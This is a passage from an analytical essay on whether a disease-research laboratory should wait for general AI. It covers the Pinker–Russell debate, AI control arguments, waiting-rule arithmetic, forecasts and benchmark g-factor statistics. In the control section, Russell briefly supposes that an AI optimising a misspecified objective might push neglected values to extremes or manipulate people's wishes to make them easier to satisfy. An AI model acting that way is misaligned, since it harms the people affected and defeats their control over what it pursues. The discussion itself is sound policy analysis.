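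The drawbacks of handing over work are harder for Drexler to dismiss, although integration alone does not prevent errors. GPT-6 Astra's modest score on multi-step workflows suggests that long jobs remained difficult for a single model too. Drexler also thinks effective human oversight adds value in design work, where clients often learn what they want only by seeing proposals. When clients already know exactly what they want, that advantage shrinks and the agent looks more attractive.

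### Pinker, Russell and whether intelligence is general

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, doubts that there is a general ability for anyone to build. He debated the question with Russell in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), and does not think intelligence is a single power that a squirrel has a little of, a person more and a future machine more still. People imagine a superintelligence that cures cancer or brings peace to the Middle East, he said, but they do not explain what its intelligence would consist of or what would count as a solution. He said one could replace "superintelligence" with "magic" in many of these discussions and the sentences would read the same.

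He also objected that if deep learning works by finding patterns in examples, a system meant to cure cancer would need to learn from something like 60 million other diseases and their cures.

Russell accepted that there is no single scale but thought none was necessary. He said it is reasonable to call people more intelligent than chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees can remember 20-digit numbers much better. To describe generality without a scale, he returned to the restrictions that researchers would have to remove from a Go program, such as its need to see the whole board. He said that researchers who have mastered Go look for methods that still work without one of these restrictions, rather than moving on to chess with three queens.

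Another restriction is size. A game of Go has a couple of hundred moves, with a couple of hundred options at each. A person has about 600 muscles and can move each about ten times a second. That makes 6,000 possible commands a second, or a trillion in a little over five years, and people make plans longer than that.

This answers Pinker's objection to the word "intelligence", because a method that needs fewer restrictions is more general even if nobody can measure how general it is. But Russell did not show that one method can work without any of the restrictions. Hidden information might require one technique and long plans another, and the result might look more like Pinker's set of tools than a general intelligence. Russell admitted that generality still had to be defined properly, and that most definitions amount to saying humans are general because they can do what humans do. His best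 evidence was that most people could do most jobs, from carpentry to medicine, at least reasonably well.

Pinker's argument about 60 million diseases has become weaker since 2020, because people now use general models for many problems that nobody has prepared worked examples for. Neither Pinker nor Russell expected deep learning alone to get very far. Pinker complained that if he asked an assistant for music players without a camera, it would list players and discuss their cameras. Russell said a deep-learning system could not read a book and use what it had learned to design a radio telescope. Astra's range of tasks suggests that both underestimated the approach. This is a bigger problem for Pinker's position, since Russell always expected machines to become general by some route. Astra's range still does not prove that a single ability lies behind the different skills.

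They also debated why anyone would want more than tools made for particular purposes. Pinker expects enormous benefits from AI, and his examples are specific jobs: picking fruit, mining coal, lifting elderly people so that they can stay at home, and preventing many of the 1.25 million road deaths a year. He also doubts that a more general system would be as fast as its admirers suppose, because it would have to learn about the physical world by experiment, and experiments can go only as fast as physical processes allow. This is a serious point for disease, where somebody has to wait for patients to respond, although a better designer might need fewer trials.

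Russell calls fewer medical errors and safer cars "a tiny, tiny footnote" to what AI could do. He wants to take human labour out of expensive services so that poor countries can have them. He said that many African countries spend less than $10 per person a year on health, and that such a country's whole health budget would pay to train one neurosurgeon in the United States. The second claim is an exaggeration, since at $10 each, a country of ten million people would have a budget of $100 million. The shortage of expertise is real, but Pinker could reply that a robot neurosurgeon is also a tool made for a purpose. Russell's argument also requires that there be too many such services, from brain surgery to village railways, to automate separately.

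Most experts expected something like superintelligent AI around the middle of the century. Russell, who called himself more conservative, was reasonably confident only that it would arrive by the end of the century. If a laboratory had waited because of that forecast, hardly any of its patients would have lived to see a cure.

### Control before general AI

In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Russell put the problem of controlling AI ahead of both general AI and its uses. A World Economic Forum interviewer asked him whether companies should try to build general-purpose AI. Russell said they should not, unless they already knew how to keep control of it and ensure that its effect on society was positive. Going ahead without that knowledge, he said, would be like generating nuclear power with uncontained explosions because nobody had worked out how to contain the reaction. He had also signed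 an open letter calling for a six-month pause on more powerful models. That October, Wanger reports in *We need to move beyond the idea that AI is the solution*, Russell told a meeting in Dubai that the existing answers were partial, did not scale and could not compete with what companies were already selling.

Russell explained to Pinker why he thinks control is hard. Engineers normally give a machine an objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. If the objective leaves out something people care about, the machine may push that thing to an extreme whenever doing so helps achieve the objective. Adding more objectives does not remove the problem, because any set of them amounts to a ranking of possible futures, which can also leave something out. Nobody listing human values would think to include the colour of the sky, yet many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange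 with pink stripes. Russell proposes building a machine that is uncertain about what people want and therefore acts more cautiously. He admits that such a machine might change people's wishes to make them easier to satisfy, and that nobody knows which changes would be acceptable.

Pinker replied that control is part of ordinary engineering. Car designers care about speed, but they also give the car brakes, a steering wheel and a muffler, and they test it before they sell it. If he is right, control cannot be solved first, because engineers learn how to control a machine while they are building it.

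Russell does not trust tests to do this. Intel tested the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a bug. Testing a very powerful AI system would also mean simulating the world it would act in. He also recalled an exchange with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who said somebody would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it around the world. A moment later, LeCun explained that Facebook had stopped optimising for clicks because that was the incorrect objective.

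The story is a good answer to LeCun, but it complicates Russell's order of work. The program that chose what Facebook's users saw was specialised and, by his account, very simple. So specialised systems also pose a control problem, and nobody proposes postponing all of them until it is solved. Pinker seems right that some of the necessary knowledge comes only from building things. Russell's demand makes most sense for machines so powerful that people might not get a second try.

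Even then, it is hard to carry out. Russell does not say how anyone would recognise that control had been solved, and a careless developer may overtake a careful one who waits. He wants governments to prevent this by requiring systems that are safe by design, much as they do with aircraft.

A laboratory working on a disease could carry on while general AI remains unsolved. Russell told the World Economic Forum that it was perfectly acceptable for a licensed doctor to use AI in diagnosis, though he said most medical systems failed to meet the official American guidelines. In Dubai, he also warned against "solutionism", the belief that machine learning can solve any problem if it has enough data. He gave the example of software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. Computer scientists ask whether the software is good at that task, he argued, when they should ask whether the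 emergency room works better with or without it.

### Building tools instead

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, would leave general AI unbuilt, at least for a while. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for closing the "gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose, and for building powerful, trustworthy tools instead. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he argued for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, backed by legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation.

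The line he draws does not exactly separate specialised systems from general ones. A general model that answers a chemist's questions may count as a tool if it cannot act on its own. The laboratory could then keep using general models under supervision, and would give up only the machine that runs the whole project.

The usual reply is that relying on narrow tools forgoes the larger benefit. Russell's remark about a footnote is one version of this reply, and his figure of $13.5 quadrillion indicates the sums at stake. If general AI would cure thousands of diseases sooner, some people who might have lived will die during the ban. *A song for a better future with AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that narrow tools such as AlphaFold can help people achieve almost everything they could achieve with AGI. If true, this would defeat the payoff claim, but one success with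 proteins is weak evidence for it. Protein folding met all three of Hassabis's conditions for a problem that suits present-day AI, and many other problems do not.

Aguirre makes a bolder claim in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay Keep The Future Human. He promises all of the benefits without the risks, provided that AI remains a human tool. This seems too strong, because Russell most values removing human labour from expensive services, and a tool that needs a skilled operator cannot do that. A claim that is easier to defend is that tools bring a large part of the benefit and the rest is not worth the danger.

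A ban need not last forever, and by Russell's own figures a ten-year wait would still leave about three-fifths of the value of his gain. In 2020 he did not think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because people would probably get early warnings and, if they could not solve the problem, strongly restrict further development. Aguirre wants those restrictions now. But if integrated agents are cheaper than separate services, companies will have a constant incentive to evade the restrictions.

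All five men reject strict ordering, but they disagree about the other three claims. The entries for Jordan and Pinker on payoff are inferences from their general scepticism.

| Position | Strict ordering | Speed | Payoff | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan: engineer for human needs | Denies | Denies | Doubts | Does not deny |
| Drexler: develop services | Denies | Denies for a single agent | Denies for a single agent | Accepts |
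| Pinker: build tools for specific problems | Denies | Denies | Doubts | Does not deny |
| Russell: solve control first | Denies | Takes no position | Accepts | Accepts |
| Aguirre: build tools instead | Denies | Takes no position | Denies | Takes no position |

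## Formal models of when waiting for a better tool pays

The dispute about speed is partly a scheduling problem. If tools keep getting faster, a laboratory that starts later may finish sooner. Astronomers have worked out when this happens for long computations and for journeys to other stars, and the same arithmetic applies to a laboratory trying to cure a disease. The job lengths and rates of progress assumed for that laboratory are only illustrative.

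### The waiting rule

In a half-serious 1999 paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues considered an astronomer with a fixed budget for one computer. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. An astronomer who buys now has to use a slower machine until the calculation ends, so one who waits and buys a faster machine may finish earlier.

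Suppose a job would take *W* months with today's tool, and tools double in speed every *d* months. After a wait of *w* months the job itself takes *W*·2^(−*w*/*d*) months, so

total time = *w* + *W*·2^(−*w*/*d*).

One more month of waiting adds a month to the first term and shrinks the second by a fraction of about (ln 2)/*d*, where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is roughly 0.693. Waiting therefore pays only while the remaining job is longer than *d*/ln 2. At the best moment to start, it is exactly that long, which gives

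best wait = *d*·log₂(*W*·ln 2/*d*)
shortest total = best wait + *d*/ln 2.

If *W*, the time a job would take on today's computer, is less than *d*/ln 2, where *d* is the time computer speed takes to double, the job should start immediately. For an 18-month doubling time, the threshold is 26 months. Gottbrath and colleagues found that a calculation that would take 41.2 months on today's computer finishes 3.25 months sooner if it starts a year later on a faster one.

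Now suppose the laboratory's project would take ten years with today's AI, and AI tools double in speed every year, so *W* = 120 and *d* = 12. The threshold is 17.3 months. The first month of waiting saves nearly seven months of work, so waiting is worthwhile at first. The best plan is to wait about 33.5 months, work for 17.3 and finish after about 51 months instead of 120.

Under these assumptions, waiting is clearly better than starting now. But any better tool would bring this gain, including a specialised one, so the result supports the speed claim only if the improvement comes from work on general AI. The strict ordering claim would require a job that today's tools could never finish.

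### How far to trust the trend

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied the same reasoning to starships. He described an incentive trap in which a civilisation keeps postponing its departure because it expects a later, faster ship to overtake any ship it sends. He argued that total waiting and travel time has a minimum, so a ship that leaves when that total is lowest arrives before any that leave earlier or later.

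For Barnard's Star, six light years away, Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy as recommending leaving in about 635 years and travelling for 145, a total of about 780 years. Heller's *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) instead attributes a total of 712 years to him. The 145-year journey is at least consistent with the waiting rule if speeds double every century, as Heller says Kennedy assumed.

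Heller preferred a doubling time of 15 years, based on the increase in speed from a steam locomotive of 1804, which moved at about one metre per second, to the space probe Voyager 1, which moves at about 17 kilometres per second. With this faster growth, it pays to wait 33 years before starting a trip that would take 100 years today, and the ship arrives about 55 years from now. The threshold falls from 144 years to about 22. Whether to leave now or wait a generation before a 100-year trip therefore depends on which of two reasonable-looking readings of history one accepts.

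Readers of Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) disputed Heller's trend of growing speeds. One pointed out that aircraft speeds had levelled off decades ago and that probes leaving Earth were hardly faster than in the 1960s. Another thought transport had advanced in a series of S-shaped curves, each flattening until a new technology took over. Heller does not claim that the growth will continue. He calculates that waiting no longer gets a probe to Alpha Centauri sooner once probes reach 19.6% of the speed of light, because the trip then takes only about 22 years and a faster probe would save less time than the wait for it would take.

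*Simulations* (2012) applies the waiting rule to scientific computing but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If AI progress likewise stopped on the day the laboratory began its 33.5-month wait, the project would take 153.5 months, including the wait.

Kennedy was particularly doubtful about waiting for a breakthrough. In a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, he argued that growth is the sum of progress in many sectors, so one discovery is unlikely to change the overall rate suddenly. The waiting rule works for steady improvement, but it is little help in deciding whether to wait for general AI, which Russell thinks depends on breakthroughs whose timing no trend can predict.

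### Starting now and upgrading later

In these models, the astronomer buys only one computer and the voyagers cannot upgrade their ship. Kennedy (2013) states explicitly that the voyagers' technology stays at the same level once they leave. By contrast, a laboratory that rents a general model can switch to the next one on the day of its release.

If the laboratory starts immediately and always uses the best tool available, its speed at time *t* is 2^(*t*/*d*) times today's. Adding up the work done until it reaches *W* gives

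total time = *d*·log₂(1 + *W*·ln 2/*d*).

The ten-year project then finishes after about 36 months, 15 months sooner than with the best waiting time. By month 33.5, when the laboratory that waits starts work, the one that didn't wait has done nearly 103 of the 120 months' worth of work. Under these assumptions, waiting makes a job of any size finish later.

Starting now can be faster than waiting even if the laboratory upgrades only once. If it starts with today's tool and switches after about 32 months, it finishes after 46 months, provided the early work remains useful. If only half of that work survives the switch, the total is about 48 months. If none does, the total is 51 months, the same as if the laboratory had waited, and the wages it paid before the switch are wasted.

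How much early work stays useful after a better tool arrives depends on the kind of work. A library of measured molecules keeps its value when a better model arrives, but software written to get around the old model's weaknesses may not. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a work on the vibrations of stars, describes a parallel computer built for the research. Soon after the researchers finished it, processor speeds had quadrupled, and 16 new processors could have matched the whole machine. By then, the outdated machine had already made a new method of analysis feasible.

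Whether the extra work is worth paying for depends on the value of an earlier result. Compared with the best wait, continuous upgrading takes about 18.5 more months of work and produces the result 15 months sooner. Ignoring interest, that is worthwhile if a month of the benefit is worth more than about 1.2 months of the laboratory's costs. With a single upgrade, a month of the benefit has to be worth nearly six months of costs. A cure for a common fatal disease would easily pass either test, but a slightly better way of sorting old records might not. Even if the extra work is worthwhile, a laboratory with money for only 18 months may have to wait.

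The large number of diseases also gives less reason to wait than it might seem. Suppose the ten-year programme consists of ten separate one-year projects, and one team does them in sequence, getting the newest tool at the start of each. A one-year project is below the 17.3-month threshold, so the team should start the first immediately. It finishes all ten in about 38 months and has seven results before the patient laboratory begins. Someone facing thousands of diseases can therefore start on the easiest ones while the tools improve.

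### Work that no tool can shorten

Suppose that 48 of the 120 months are clinical trials, which have to come last and which AI cannot shorten because it cannot make patients respond faster. A better tool then speeds up only the other 72 months, and even a perfect tool available today would leave the laboratory with four years of trials. The best wait falls to about 25 months and the total rises to about 90, so waiting saves 30 months instead of 69. Starting now and upgrading continuously takes about 76 months.

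The order of the work matters as much as the amount of fixed work. If the 48 fixed months can come first, for example because patients must be followed and their records collected before any analysis, the laboratory should start at once. By the time it finished those months, tools would be 16 times faster and the other 72 months of work would take 4.5 months, for a total of 52.5 months. This is a good reason to start slow data collection early, even if one expects general AI soon. The share of fixed work in real projects needs to be measured.

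### If everyone waits

The waiting rule assumes that a laboratory's own work does not affect the pace of progress. That is reasonable for one small laboratory but not for all laboratories together. On Russell's account, people improve AI methods partly because the old ones fail on new applications. If that is right, waiting uses up a common resource, because each laboratory that waits benefits from other people's applied work while contributing none.

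If half of the pace of progress comes from applied projects, stopping all of them raises the doubling time from 12 months to 24, and the shortest total time for a laboratory that waits rises from 51 months to 78. If all progress came from applied projects, stopping them would mean that the tools never improved, and a laboratory waiting for better ones would never start. How much applied projects have contributed is a historical question.

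A laboratory could instead spend the wait helping to build general AI. This makes sense for a company like DeepMind, which may bring the date noticeably closer, but most laboratories would have only a tiny effect. If the time to general AI were inversely proportional to the number of people working on it, adding 1% to the staff would shorten a 15-month wait by four or five days. For most people trying to cure a disease, the practical choice is therefore between starting now and waiting, and it depends heavily on when general AI will arrive.

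### Two very different dates

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, meaning a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it has already reached an earlier goal, a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The 2028 date is a company's target, and a system that can improve AI may still lack the knowledge to run a drug programme.

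The expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date for a more demanding system. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does happen, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance of a date no later than 2050 gives about a 40% chance by 2050, but this is rough because the two medians may come from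 different people.

These experts may underestimate the pace of progress. In the same survey, they expected that by the end of 2026 the longest software tasks a model could complete with 80% success would take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR added a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. One prediction about software is weak evidence about 2050, but it is a reason not to treat the panel's median as a safe lower limit.

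To show how much general AI's arrival date matters, this example assumes that today's tools do not improve until it arrives, and that it then does the remaining work ten times faster. The tenfold speed-up is invented, and treating OpenAI's automated researcher as general AI is generous. The ten-year project would take the following number of months, counted from December 2026.

| General AI arrives | Start now, keep today's tool | Wait for general AI | Start now and switch |
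|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 120 | 27 | 25.5 |
| March 2030 | 120 | 51 | 47 |
| Mid-2039 | 120 | 162 | 120 |
| Mid-2050 | 120 | 294 | 120 |

If OpenAI's date is right and means what the example assumes, waiting finishes nearly eight years sooner than persisting with today's tool. If the panel's median is right, waiting finishes more than fourteen years later, and it is slower even at the date to which the experts gave a conditional one-in-four chance. A laboratory that can switch tools doesn't have to decide which forecast is right, since starting now is at least as fast in every row.

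If the laboratory cannot switch, it can still set a deadline, waiting until March 2028 and then starting with today's tool if nothing better has arrived. If a tool that misses the deadline is assumed to be decades away, this plan beats starting now, on average, when the chance of arrival by the deadline is more than about 14%. Waiting without a deadline, possibly until mid-2050, would require a chance of about 65%. So someone who thinks OpenAI's target is probably wrong could still reasonably accept a short wait, but hardly an open-ended one.

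### What a slowdown would change

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has acted on something like the speed claim. He started as a biologist, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he recalls moving to AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up biomedical research. He now wants AI companies to slow down, though not to halt technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make the models safe. He still expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

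If a two-year slowdown moved the arrival of general AI from March 2028 to March 2030, the waiting laboratory would finish after 51 months instead of 27. The delay would harm patients, but waiting would still be faster than working for 120 months with today's tool. If general AI were due in 2050, waiting would be slower even without the slowdown. In this example, waiting is faster if general AI arrives before December 2035, so a two-year slowdown reverses the choice only for someone who had expected it between the end of 2033 and the end of 2035. With 48 months of trials at the end, that period runs from spring 2030 to spring 2032.

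The slowdown Anthropic has adopted is much smaller. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model and a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of the length Amodei proposes would total 12 to 18 months, close to his extra year. Researchers can still use the new model to work on a disease during the 14-day wait.

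Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Such a delay could change the laboratory's decision. Waiting would become slower than carrying on with today's tool if the better tool arrived nearly eight years after OpenAI's date, or a little over four years after it if the project ends with 48 months of trials.

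A slowdown would not automatically move money and computers to medical work. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons. OpenAI reports that in the training work it analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. An increase for its other models offset about 85% of that drop.

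## Theory and benchmark statistics on whether capability is general

The examples of waiting assumed that general AI would do a laboratory's remaining work ten times faster, whatever the laboratory was working on. That is plausible only if ability is general, meaning that a machine that is good at most other tasks will probably be good at the laboratory's too. People often conclude too much from a well-known theorem that seems to rule out general ability, and from test-score statistics that seem to confirm that it exists.

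### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a learner must predict whether a drug works for a third patient, given the results for the first two. If 1 means the drug works and 0 means it does not, there are eight possible sets of results for the three patients: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111.

Whatever the first two results are, exactly two of the eight possible answers fit them, and those two disagree about the third patient. After a 0 and a 1, for example, the candidates are 010 and 011, so either prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Every learner is therefore right for half of the eight answers, whether it copies the previous result, reverses it or uses an elaborate theory of medicine.

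David Wolpert proved the general version of the no-free-lunch theorem in 1996. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling things 0 or 1, every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right. Specialised learners also average 50%, so the theorem doesn't prove that each problem needs its own specially designed learner, although people often cite it as proof of that. A specialised learner does better only if somebody knows which answers are likely, and knowledge that applies to many problems can help a broad learner too.

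Suppose the three patients are in order of age, and the drug's effect changes at most once as patients get older. That rules out 010 and 101. A learner that copies the second result is now right in four of the six remaining cases, while one that reverses it is right in only two. If many drugs follow this pattern, the same copying rule works for all of them.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that real problems do share regularities of this kind. They measure regularity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A very short program can produce a trillion zeros. But nearly all possible strings require a program about as long as the string itself, and at most one string in 524,288 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. So an average over all possible datasets is almost entirely an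 average over noise, from which nobody could learn anything.

The labels in real datasets are not random. Goldblum and colleagues compressed them using trained neural networks, which would be impossible if they were. They also rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into pictures and gave them to networks designed for vision. The pictures looked nothing like photographs, but the networks still fitted the correct labels better than random labels. The language model GPT-3 assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and so did even language models that had not yet been trained.

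This is a good argument against the claim that the theorem rules out broad problem-solvers, but it does not show that a broad learner is as good as a specialised one. A vision network can learn something about airline delays without predicting them as well as a model designed for that task, and a laboratory that knows a lot about proteins may still gain by building that knowledge into its system.

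### A formula for general ability

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define general ability for any machine at all. They collected psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*.

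Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer can describe and whose rewards add up to no more than 1. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, so each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight.

Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally. This weighting serves the same purpose as the rule about age in the drug example. They justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Under this weighting, an agent that looks for simple patterns will do well on average.

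A specialist scores badly on Legg and Hutter's measure. If chess took 200 bits more to describe than some simple guessing game, its weight would be 2^200 times smaller, and playing it perfectly would add almost nothing to an agent's total score. They therefore rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned it rewards.

The formula makes "general" precise, but it is little help in choosing a system. Nobody can compute the score, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed exactly. Legg and Hutter were unsure that people would score very high, since much of the human brain is specialized for processing input from human senses. A system that cured a major disease and did nothing else might score as low as Deep Blue. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also disputes the choice of weights, rejecting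 the appeal to Occam's razor.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people are under the illusion that their own intelligence is general, and he gave chess as an example. Good play requires searching a huge tree of possible moves, he said, and people have too little memory to do that well.

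Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning, which is the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem. But he argued that a general system could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He thought that brains and large AI models came close to this. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

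LeCun and Hassabis were partly talking about different things, since LeCun meant what a system can do with limited resources and Hassabis meant what it could do without limits. A laboratory's resources are limited, so Hassabis's point about what is possible in principle gives it little reason to expect help soon. The 747 example supports his case better. Like Russell's point that most people can do most jobs, it suggests that a single learner can be valuable in many fields without being the best possible in any.

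LeCun returned to the subject in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper he wrote with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues. They answer Hassabis that even if brains can in principle compute anything, real brains handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People call the chess champion Magnus Carlsen good at chess because they compare him with other people, but he isn't good compared with a computer.

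Their main argument for specialisation is that if a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over more and more tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero. They therefore find it highly unlikely that one AI asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would beat a specialist at either, and they cite AlphaFold as an example of what concentrating on one problem can achieve. They add that training a system on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, which researchers call negative transfer.

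The energy argument holds only if the tasks have little in common. Suppose each task takes 100 units of training, but 80 of those units go to skills that every task requires. A thousand separate systems then need 100,000 units, while one system for all thousand tasks needs 80 + 20 × 1,000 = 20,080. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared structure can help. They also count a large model as specialising when it sends different queries to different parts of itself. By that definition, a general model can have as much specialisation as they want, so the theory no longer favours building separate systems.

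They want the field to aim for a system that can learn to beat people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would judge it by how fast it learns. This goal is very close to Russell's definition of general-purpose AI and, if anything, more demanding. So despite its title, the paper gives only mixed support to a laboratory that wants to start with a specialised system. It recommends the strongest available specialised systems for medicine and science, but someone could equally read it as advice to build the fast learner first and specialise it afterwards, which is close to Hassabis's two steps.

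LeCun and Hassabis disagreed less about the AI systems of the time. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both doubted large language models would lead to human-level intelligence. Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" it.

### How to find a general factor in test scores

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. He called what the tests had in common the g factor, for general intelligence. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general" in this tradition refers to correlations between abilities, not to having many of them.

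A small invented example shows how the calculation works. Four models take three tests:

| Model | Reading | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 80 |

The average on each test is 50. Multiplying each model's distance from the average in reading by its distance in coding, then adding the results, gives 900 + 100 + 300 + 300 = 1,600. Dividing this by 2,000, the sum of the squared distances on either test, gives a correlation of 0.8. Reading and maths also correlate at 0.8, and coding and maths at 0.6.

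Principal component analysis then rescales each test to a variance of 1 and finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The weights are 0.61 for reading and 0.56 each for coding and maths, so the result is almost a plain average. Its variance is 2.47, out of a total of 3 for the three tests, so it accounts for 82% of the variation. A second component, which accounts for 13%, contrasts coding with maths.

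Even with such a strong general factor, the best model overall is not the best at everything. D has the highest general score, but C beats it by 20 points at coding, so C is the better choice for a laboratory that mostly needs software.

### What the early studies found

Real scores look much like the invented ones. For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023, updated 2024), Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models from the Hugging Face website. They removed models that were too similar to one another and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialised knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Ilić and Gignac used factor analysis, a related method that separates what tests share from what is peculiar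 to each, and found that the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, compared with 40–50% in people.

They had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but that model did not fit the data. They found only one narrower ability, which combined knowledge with reading.

Several things suggest that this exaggerates how general the models were. Nine of the 12 tests came from a single battery of multiple-choice exam questions, and none tested spatial ability. On many of the tests, the scores appear to fall into two clumps, so part of the correlation may only reflect the difference between models that could cope with such exams and models that couldn't. Long tests also measure more reliably and so correlate more strongly. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human range. They leave open whether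 their factor reflects intelligence or just achievement, meaning what the models had learned from their training data.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 base models, which have been pretrained but not tuned further. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that a developer trains in the same way at different sizes. The eight benchmarks included common sense, school mathematics and programming. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%. The second component mainly reflected mathematics and coding, and the third programming.

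They also showed that these few numbers could predict more complicated behaviour. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over several steps. Programming ability mattered most. This is probably the best evidence in these early studies that a general score is useful, because the simple benchmarks contained no tasks of this kind.

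The number of factors is less certain than their existence. Ruan and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Ilić in which one factor explained 85% of the variation, and another by Ryan Burnell and others in which three factors together explained 82%. *ADELE technical blog* treats this conflict as a sign that researchers have not yet assembled a broad enough set of tests, which took psychologists decades to do for people.

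The correlations also depend on which systems are tested, and all these samples consist of language models, most of which their developers meant for many uses. Suppose the invented table had a fifth model, E, that scored 100 at coding and 0 on the other two tests. Coding's correlation with reading would fall from 0.8 to −0.1, and its correlation with maths from 0.6 to −0.2. One specialist is enough to make coding look unrelated to the other skills, at least in a table this small. A laboratory therefore can't use a general factor among language models to judge how they compare with a system like AlphaFold, which was never given the tests.

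### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Newer models that do well on one benchmark still tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. One would expect a much larger drop if the categories tested unrelated skills.

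These correlations call for some caution because a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included. Epoch AI also warns that correlations are inflated for benchmarks covering many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Correlations among models of the same age would be more informative for someone choosing between those models.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to benchmark scores and compares the components with those in random data of the same shape. One component is far larger than chance would produce, and a second is borderline. Models that score high on the second, which Epoch AI calls "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, are good at working as agents but bad at vision and, apparently, at mathematics.

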